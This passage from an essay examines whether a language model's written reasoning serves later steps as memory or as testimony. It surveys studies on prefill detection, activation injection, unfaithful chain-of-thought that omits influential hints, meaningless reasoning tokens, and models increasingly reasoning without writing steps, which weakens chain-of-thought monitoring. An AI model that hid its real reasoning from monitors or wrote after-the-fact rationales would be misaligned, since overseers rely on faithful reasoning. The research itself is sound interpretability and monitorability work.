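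Nobody can yet do this to Jane, but researchers do something similar to a language model when they put text, called a prefill, in the model's turn, as Tsui did. If the prefill is another model's working, that other model did reach the conclusion, so the case is a little like Jane's. If the researcher made up "17 × 20 = 350", nobody reached that conclusion, so the line is more like a forgery than a quasi-memory. In either case, the model might go on to write "as I worked out earlier".

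### Do models notice the change?

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They collected the models' reasoning on science questions, general exam questions and competition mathematics, and edited it in six ways: inserting an irrelevant step, removing a step, deleting the last half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing a whole passage, or substituting another model's reasoning on the same problem. In the detection tests, they left half of the texts unedited, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

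The researchers warned the models that someone might have modified their reasoning and asked whether anyone had. The models' accuracy was usually a little above 50%, and often not significantly above it. Even when the researchers had deleted the whole second half of the reasoning, most results on the science and general questions were no better than chance. Without the warning, the models didn't comment on the changes.

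On the general exam questions, no model was significantly better at spotting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's, so the results give no sign that models are especially familiar with their own reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also stated when the reasoning came from another model.

Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of change they had made to a single step and asked where it was. On the general questions, the models found paraphrased and deleted steps only a few percent of the time. They found the irrelevant inserted step much more often, from 42.5% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. That step was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to spot in a statistics problem. When the researchers inserted a sentence that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step, detection accuracy fell below 50%,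 lower than a model would have scored by always answering "no".

When the models detected edits, they seem to have relied on inconsistencies in the text rather than memory of the original. Kimi K2.5 detected one deletion because the reasoning went through options A to G and then jumped to I. Qwen3-235B detected a substitution because the option labels didn't match the question. A reader who had never seen the original reasoning could have caught both.

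### Noticing and resisting

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 was better at recognizing text it had not written. They used harmless preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then put an argument for one option in the model's turn, as the start of its reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether the earlier text was its own, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

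When the inserted reasoning argued against its usual preference, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on altered text and the accuracy on unaltered text. Opus 4.5 never disowned unaltered text, so it must have caught about 35% of the insertions:

$$\frac{0.352 + 1}{2} = 0.676.$$

With the strongest prompting it caught 95%. Warning models in advance about inserted text generally raised detection, but it also produced more false alarms.

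Wang and colleagues also recorded resistance, their term for a final answer that departs from the inserted argument. Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time. Judging by their figures, the cases with altered reasoning divide roughly as follows.

| Opus 4.5's verdict on the inserted reasoning | Resisted it | Went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not me" | 24% | 11% |
| "Me" | 25% | 40% |

If noticing and resisting were unrelated, only about 17% of cases would fall in the top left cell, so the two are somewhat related. But in more than a third of cases, Opus 4.5 did one without the other. With inserted answers, it disowned the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08.

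Noticing inserted reasoning and resisting it also depend on different features of the text. Anthropic's models disowned the inserted reasoning more often when another model had reworded it, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. For all eight models in the main experiment, resistance depended much more on whether the argument opposed the model's usual preference. A model that nearly always chooses indie games may return to them without noticing the insertion.

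### Why the two studies differ

The studies' findings differ less than their headline figures suggest. Only four of the eight models Wang and colleagues tested recognized insertions better than chance, and even the best of them missed about two thirds of the altered reasoning without special prompting.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the models. Napa and colleagues suspect that closed models are the best at detecting inserted text, but they couldn't test this because outsiders can't insert text into those models' hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues got around this by opening a block labelled as thinking in Claude's visible reply. Such a block isn't quite the same as hidden reasoning, and its unusual format might have made some insertions easier to notice.

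The two studies also used different material. Two competent solvers of the same equation will write many of the same steps, whereas it is easier to tell who wrote an argument for blockbusters. Four of Napa and colleagues' six edits also left at least half of the model's own words in place. Their closest match to Wang and colleagues' test replaced all of the model's reasoning with another model's, and detection was modest there too. Neither study separates the effect of the models from the effect of the material.

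Wang and colleagues' other tests suggest that "not me" doesn't always mean that a model has recognized another writer. Some models were more likely to claim authorship of software work when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Opus 4.6 denied doing most of its successful work. The testing software had also added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

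A better controlled test gave 14 models the same conversations, with either the original turn or a replacement. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replacement as more suspicious than an original in about 80% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.80). When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned a possible replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

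### The word "bread"

These tests don't show how a model decides that it didn't write something. It might judge the text by itself or compare it with what it was about to write. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models without changing the text.

In the experiment, the user asks the model what word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, for example one about an old clock ticking on the wall. The researcher writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Normally the model replies that it was an accident.

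To get a pattern of activity that stood for bread, Lindsey recorded the network's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. He then reran the conversation with the same text, but added this pattern to the network's activity while it processed the sentence about the clock. This time the model was more likely to say that it had meant "bread", and it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

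Two controls make this more convincing. Lindsey also tried adding the pattern for a different word, to check that the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network. He also added the right pattern *after* the inserted word, during the question about whether it was an accident, but this didn't have a similar effect. So the model's answer depends on what the network represented before the word appeared, not only on how well the word fits the visible text.

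Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Disavowals fell most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and fell less in many of the other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest for patterns added slightly more than halfway through the model's layers.

The added pattern can affect a later turn because it changes the keys and values that the cache stores for the sentence.

In a follow-up experiment, G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They wrote the start of each answer, such as "Haggis is", and asked the model to report at the end whether someone had supplied it. For five such topics, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the cached vectors for the user's request with those from a different request, such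 as one to describe haggis. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

They could also make the model deny writing text that it had written freely. They let it choose a food, then replaced the cached vectors for the question with those from the question about haggis. For each of the eight topics they tried, the model falsely reported a prefill for at least one timing of the replacement. This could work even when they made the replacement after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. By then, the replacement couldn't have affected the answer, so it must have affected the comparison between the answer and the stored vectors.

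However, the model may have been comparing the answer with what it took the question to be, rather than with a stored *intention*. The replacement vectors came from a request to describe haggis, and "Haggis is" is a natural way to begin a reply to that request, whoever writes it. This comparison would still use stored information about the earlier context, but a person could do much the same by rereading the question.

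### Sensing that something is wrong

Researchers have studied a related ability in more detail. They tell a model that they may inject a "thought" into its activity, add a pattern in some trials, and ask the model whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey used this test, and Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) repeated it on two large open models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) used it to study the circuits in a smaller model.

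Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test more like the "bread" experiment. They added the pattern only during the first exchange of a conversation with wording fixed in advance, and removed it before asking about it. The model therefore couldn't infer the injection from strange words in its own output, and any trace had to come from the cache. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After they added a document about how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%.

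| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |

These rates are not strictly comparable. The second and third rows, from Lederman and Mahowald, exclude incoherent answers and give the rate at whichever layer worked best. The last row gives the probability of the answer "yes", while the other rows count written answers.

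Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. If the injected pattern's meaning had been available to the model, its mistakes should have been closer to the right answer. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the reply than right ones. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern before the model began its reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. This suggests that adding the pattern during the reply had made the model more likely to write the word.

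Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the network's internals, where they found that noticing an injection and naming it use largely separate mechanisms. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results fit the theory less well. Their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine even after they had removed the injected pattern. It never identified "bread", but with the most favourable prompt it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time.

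Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right about this test, their theory doesn't easily explain Lindsey's experiment with "bread". A general signal that something is unusual should make a model more likely to disown a word, but in that experiment the injection made it less likely to. It seems the network must compare the stored pattern with the word, so the pattern's content matters. It could do this without being able to name the pattern, just as people can recognize a name they couldn't recall.

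The results also depend heavily on details of the setup. *Latent Introspection* reports that a vague question followed by meaningless filler text gave 84% balanced accuracy, better than any accurate explanation of the injection. The explanatory document helped the Qwen model but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes 400 trials on one of Lederman and Mahowald's two models, with no successes. That attempt used a compressed version of the model, only two concepts and a stricter definition of success, so it doesn't contradict their detection rates. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that open models' reports of injected thoughts may only reflect a disturbance of their output, which could also make a model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found this problem at many layers,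 but not all.

### "Would I have written this?"

Lindsey's experiment and its follow-up suggest that a network compares a piece of text with what it expected at that point. This is useful evidence about who wrote the text. Suppose that after "17 × 20 =" a network gives "340" a probability of 0.99 and "350" a probability of 0.001. In one run in a hundred, someone inserts a number there, choosing between "340" and "350" by tossing a coin. If the text contains "350", the probability that someone inserted it is

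$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83.$$

If the text contains "340", the same calculation gives about 0.005. The network can therefore flag "350" as fairly suspicious. But no network, however good, could detect that a person had inserted "340", because the same text produces the same computation whoever wrote it.

The comparison can also go wrong in the other direction. If the sampler happens to draw "350", the model may well treat the number as text it did not write, even though the run produced it. That would misidentify the number's source, but doubting the number would still be right.

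So the network checks whether it *would* have written the token, not whether it did. People sometimes do this too, for instance when they deny having sent a rude email because they would never use such language. But a person can usually also remember writing a draft, which someone else reading the same draft can't. In normal use, the text determines the model's stored vectors, so they give it no extra information of this kind. Only Lindsey's added pattern made them differ from what the text determined.

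A model can also recognize its own text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens. Each of five large models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In the 70-billion Llama, explicit verdicts about prefills seemed to use a different mechanism. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers transferred only the part of the change that lay in the network's representations of surprise and entropy, but changed when they transferred only the rest.

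Lower entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next words, but it doesn't imply that the model relies more on the text's content. For example, the model could assign a high probability to "However" without relying much on that content.

### Remembering that it was mine

If the "bread" experiment shows a kind of memory, it is memory of authorship. When the model is asked whether it intended a word in its reply, its answer depends on something stored before that word. This differs from Burge's preservative memory, which keeps a conclusion available for later use. The astronomer in the earlier example remembers writing page 12 but not how she got the figure on it. Someone can also use a figure without knowing that they worked it out themselves, just as Burge's mathematician can use a lemma without thinking about who proved it.

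"Bread" is also a poor test of preservation because it was supposed to be the first word that came to mind, so it needed no justification and the model had nothing to conclude from it. With Lindsey's added pattern, the model accepted the word and explained why it had chosen it, which was closer to a false memory. The pattern wasn't a quasi-memory, because nobody had thought of bread on reading about the clock.

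A better test would measure *reliance*. A researcher could insert "17 × 20 = 350" in the model's turn, add a pattern for "350" to the activity just before it, and see whether the model becomes more likely to continue to "418". If it does, information about what the network expected affects how later steps use a line. If the model only becomes more likely to say that it meant "350", its reports about authorship are separate from its use of the number. The second outcome is quite possible, because Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 often disowned text but still followed it.

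Burge might still insist on some link between the two. He thought a reasoner has to retain its earlier steps as steps it took itself, and the stored vectors could in principle mark them as its own. But the mark he had in mind doesn't come from asking whether one would have taken the step, and it would be odd if someone else could produce it by guessing the right number.

### Must a later step know whose line it is?

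A later step does not seem to need the ability to tell "340" from an inserted line in order to be entitled to rely on it. If people had to meet that requirement, they would have to give up many beliefs like Christensen's about India. The requirement would be even harsher for a network, which could never rely on its own most predictable arithmetic, because a stranger could have inserted the same line.

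On the memory view, it matters whether the run really reached the conclusion, but a later step doesn't need to be able to check this. Barnett would object if a difference that a hearer can't detect mattered in testimony, but many preservativists accept that such a difference can matter in memory.

The testimony answer doesn't require the ability to tell sources apart either, since a hearer can believe a true statement without knowing exactly who made it, provided that statements reaching her in this way are usually true. But that ability can still make her more reliable. Suppose 99.9% of a model's own arithmetic lines are true but only half of inserted ones are. If one line in a thousand is inserted, 99.85% of all lines are true, and recognizing insertions would add almost nothing. If one line in five is inserted, only about 90% are true, so recognizing insertions could help much more.

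In that second case, if a model caught and ignored 35% of the insertions, about 93% of the lines it kept would be true. If it caught 95%, about 99.3% would be true. These calculations use Opus 4.5's detection rates for preference questions, and its rates for arithmetic might be quite different. They also assume that the model never rejects its own lines, which is doubtful at the higher detection rate.

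If a model has evidence that someone often edits its reasoning text, that evidence undermines its justification for relying on the text, whether as memory or as testimony. If the text is memory, the model has reason to doubt that there was an earlier conclusion to preserve, and if it is testimony, reason to doubt the source. The model could regain some of that justification by checking the lines themselves, which doesn't require knowing who wrote them.

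Recognizing an insertion isn't always a reason to reject it. Napa and colleagues mention that someone may want to give a model reasoning from a stronger one. A model that rejected every inserted line would lose this help and give its own conclusions a special status that Christensen says they don't have. If the stronger model is right 99% of the time and the weaker one 80%, the weaker model does better to keep an inserted line unless it sees a mistake in it.

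Authorship matters when a line is about its author. "I prefer blockbusters" gives no information about Opus 4.5's preferences if a researcher wrote it, so the model has good reason to disregard it. Authorship also matters for "I have checked this twice". If another model wrote that line and really did check the number, a later step could still use it, as Jane can use Paul's memory of Venice, by taking it to mean only that somebody checked. If a researcher made the line up, nobody checked, and a later step that skips its own check because of it has been misled.

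## Reasoning text whose content later steps do not use

A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass might write "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "408" without using the first two lines to get the third. The first two lines would then be neither memory nor testimony for the model, because both involve relying on an earlier line's content.

This could happen because the network reached 408 before it wrote any working, as people sometimes think up reasons for a choice they have already made. The lines could also help in a way unrelated to their content. Each extra token gives the network another forward pass, and it might use those passes to multiply while it writes something irrelevant.

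### Changing "340" to "320"

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a number it has written by stopping it partway through 17 × 24, after "17 × 20 = 340", changing "340" to "320" and letting it continue. A model that uses the written number will answer 388. If it still answers 408, the experimenter can delete the working and ask for the answer directly.

| How the model gets its answer | "320" replaces "340" | No working at all |
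|---|---|---|
| It uses the written number | 388 | more errors on hard sums |
| It needs the extra tokens but not their content | 408 | more errors on hard sums |
| It settled the answer beforehand | 408 | 408 |

When someone changes a number in the reasoning text, the exact value of the new answer matters. Levy and colleagues' imaginary program, which writes every intermediate number ten too high, would write "350" where it meant 340. Changing this to "320" would make the program subtract ten, add 68 and answer 378. Any change in the answer shows that the token matters, but only 388, which is 320 plus 68, shows that the model uses "320" to mean 320. Levy and colleagues draw this distinction between reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and the same tokens read as English.

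An answer of 408 is harder to interpret. The model may have read "320", found it wrong and multiplied again, in which case it did take in the content. It probably won't notice the edit, since Napa and colleagues found that models detect edits only at chance level without a warning, but it can still recognize that the number is wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking the model to pick any number between 300 and 400 and add 68. If the model writes "340" and the experimenter changes this to "320", the new number isn't a mistake. However, this only tests whether a model can use a written number when it has little other information, not whether it does so when it multiplies.

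Sampling also makes the answers vary, so the experimenter needs many runs. If the model answers 388 in 70 of 100 runs when the written number is 320, and never when it is 340, the written number determines the answer about 70% of the time.

### Early tests of reliance on reasoning text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used both methods on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also put a mistake into one sentence, let the model write the rest of the reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed.

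In one of their examples, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly closer. The model used the changed figure in its own text even though the question still said 24%.

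It didn't always do this. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Changed when cut short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
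| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model had nearly always settled its answer before it wrote anything, but it often relied on what it had written when solving the algebra problems. On the logic questions, the text often changed the model's answer but raised its accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model can rely on its text without benefiting much from it. If that text is testimony, the later step is following a source that is hardly more accurate than the model would be alone.

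Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra forward passes help when the text has no content. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had seen nothing like this text in training. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what a model could do with irrelevant tokens if it had learned to use them.

### Hints that the text leaves out

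Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. A common test is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague got 418 for 17 × 24, and the model answers 418, but its reasoning text doesn't mention the colleague. The text is then unfaithful in at least one way, because it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

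Later steps may still have used the text. The hint might have led the model to write "17 × 20 = 350", and a later step might then have added 68 to 350. That step would be using the text even though the text doesn't record where 350 came from, just as Otto can use an address without having noted who gave it to him. Alternatively, the hint could have led the model directly to 418, and the model could have written "350" to make the working fit.

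*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests takes cases in which the model used a hint silently and replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If $\hat{y}_h$ is the original answer and $\hat{y}_{h,\text{corr}}$ is the answer after the replacement, the test counts the reasoning as faithful when

$$\hat{y}_{h,\text{corr}} \neq \hat{y}_h.$$

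If the answer changes, it depended on the reasoning in some way. But replacing the reasoning with a single set of dots removes the extra passes as well as the content, so the test doesn't show which the model needed. Changing only "350" to "340" would be more informative. If the answer then became 408, the later step would have used the written number, even with the hint still in the question.

If the later step does use "350", the omission affects how well supported 418 is. On the memory answer, 418 is only as well supported as the run's trust in the colleague was, although nobody could tell this from the working.

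### Learning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *Beyond Semantics*, that reasoning tokens can be useful even when later steps do not use their content. They trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters each, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model wrote out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the squares where the route so far plus the estimated distance left is shortest. These steps have a fixed format, so a program can check every one, which it could not do for reasoning in ordinary English.

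One group of models was trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct search steps and path for each. A second group was trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with search steps from a different one. A third group was trained on paths without search steps. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for models trained on mazes without loops.

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct search steps | Another maze's search steps |
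|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

When the researchers trained models on mazes with loops instead, the gap on the caves was much larger. Models trained with another maze's steps scored 95.4%, and those trained with the correct steps scored 62.1%.

The models trained on mismatched steps never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, even when they found the path. So the path didn't follow from the content of the steps. But the accuracies alone don't show that these models needed the tokens when solving a new maze. Training on search steps, even for the wrong maze, may have helped the models learn something general about grids. Making a trained model give the path immediately, without writing any steps first, would test this.

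The tokens could also be a private code, in which a line that lists a square for exploration records something else about the maze the network is solving. One could test this by replacing the model's steps with equally well-formed steps it wrote for another maze, and checking whether the path changes.

Models trained on the correct steps didn't always write valid ones either. In a separate test, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the search length. When the search was within the training range, 87.9% of the correct paths came with a valid search, but when it was much longer, 51.8% did. Their checker rejects a whole search for a single invalid step, though, so the model may still have used most of what it wrote.

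Rewarding the models for correct paths, much as developers reward many reasoning models for correct answers, sometimes made a correct path less likely to come with a valid search. For models trained on the correct steps for mazes with loops, accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the models in the table, that share stayed at about 98% on familiar mazes. So this kind of training doesn't necessarily make the text less meaningful, but it doesn't directly reward the model for keeping it meaningful.

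It is unclear how far these results apply to large models, which learn from text where "17 × 20 = 340" usually comes before numbers that agree with it. The researchers got largely consistent results when they further trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to treating such tokens as a record of thinking. *Beyond Semantics* makes the more careful claim that the tokens can lack a meaning people can interpret, though they may sometimes have one. In arithmetic they often seem to have one, since Qwen2.5-72B adopted most of the false claims that Chen and colleagues inserted into its reasoning.

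If the tokens only provide extra passes, neither memory nor testimony fits, because the network does the computation during those passes and the meaning of the words doesn't matter. The tokens could instead be a private code. Suppose a line about the wrong maze stores the fact that the left-hand corridor is a dead end, and a later step uses that fact. This use of the line resembles preservative memory. It would be odd to call it testimony, because Burge's principle requires a hearer to understand what a statement means, and the ordinary meaning of this line concerns another maze.

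### Reasoning that never reaches the text

A model can settle on an answer before writing its reasoning only if it can reach the answer without that reasoning. Recent models can do this on much harder problems than older ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any steps, measuring difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while no model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes they track are faster than they had anticipated.

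*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well on the tasks that anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Part of the explanation is that networks have become better at predicting text. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is lower when a network gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity and some changes in a network's design improve reasoning without written steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the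 link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal vectors through the same layers several times. Looping would let a pass perform more sequential steps than its number of layers would otherwise allow, so later steps would have to defer to the text less often.

A model may use its reasoning text even when it could reach the answer without it. Astra can surely multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down, but once it has written the partial product "340", it might still use that number. However, the results of Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely less on their text when they have less need of it. They also found that larger, more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks. As models improve, they may therefore write more of their reasoning on any given problem after they have settled on the answer.

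Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for intermediate results inside the network. Its method estimates which words an internal vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers average the effect of a small change in the first on the second,

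$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

over many positions in a thousand texts. Applying $J_\ell$ to a vector then gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply.

The model seems to use these unspoken concepts in some of its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses many others.

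The researchers can also repeat the "320" test without changing the text, by swapping one such concept for another. If the network has an internal representation of 340 and swapping it for 320 changes the answer to 388, the model was using the unwritten number. An experimenter could then change only the text in some runs and only the internal number in others, to see which one the answer depends on.

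If the network computed 408 before writing any working, the later step that writes "408" relies on neither line, so the lines serve as neither memory nor testimony for that step. A user who reads them still gets something like testimony about 17 × 20, and if the user then asks what 17 × 20 is, the model may well copy "340" from its text. Whether a line is idle therefore depends on which later step is being considered.

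The answer could still involve memory of something other than the text. Suppose the network works out 340 at the position just after "17 × 20 =", the experimenter changes the written number to "320", and the model still answers 408. The later step may have multiplied again, relying on nothing earlier, or it may have taken 340 from the vectors cached at that position. The experimenter could test this by changing only those vectors, so that they also represent 320, and leaving the rest of the network free to multiply. If the answer then becomes 388, the later step was using the stored result.

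A result kept in this way fits the description of memory better than any written line does. It exists only because the network calculated it, and there is no sentence that the later step could have relied on as testimony.
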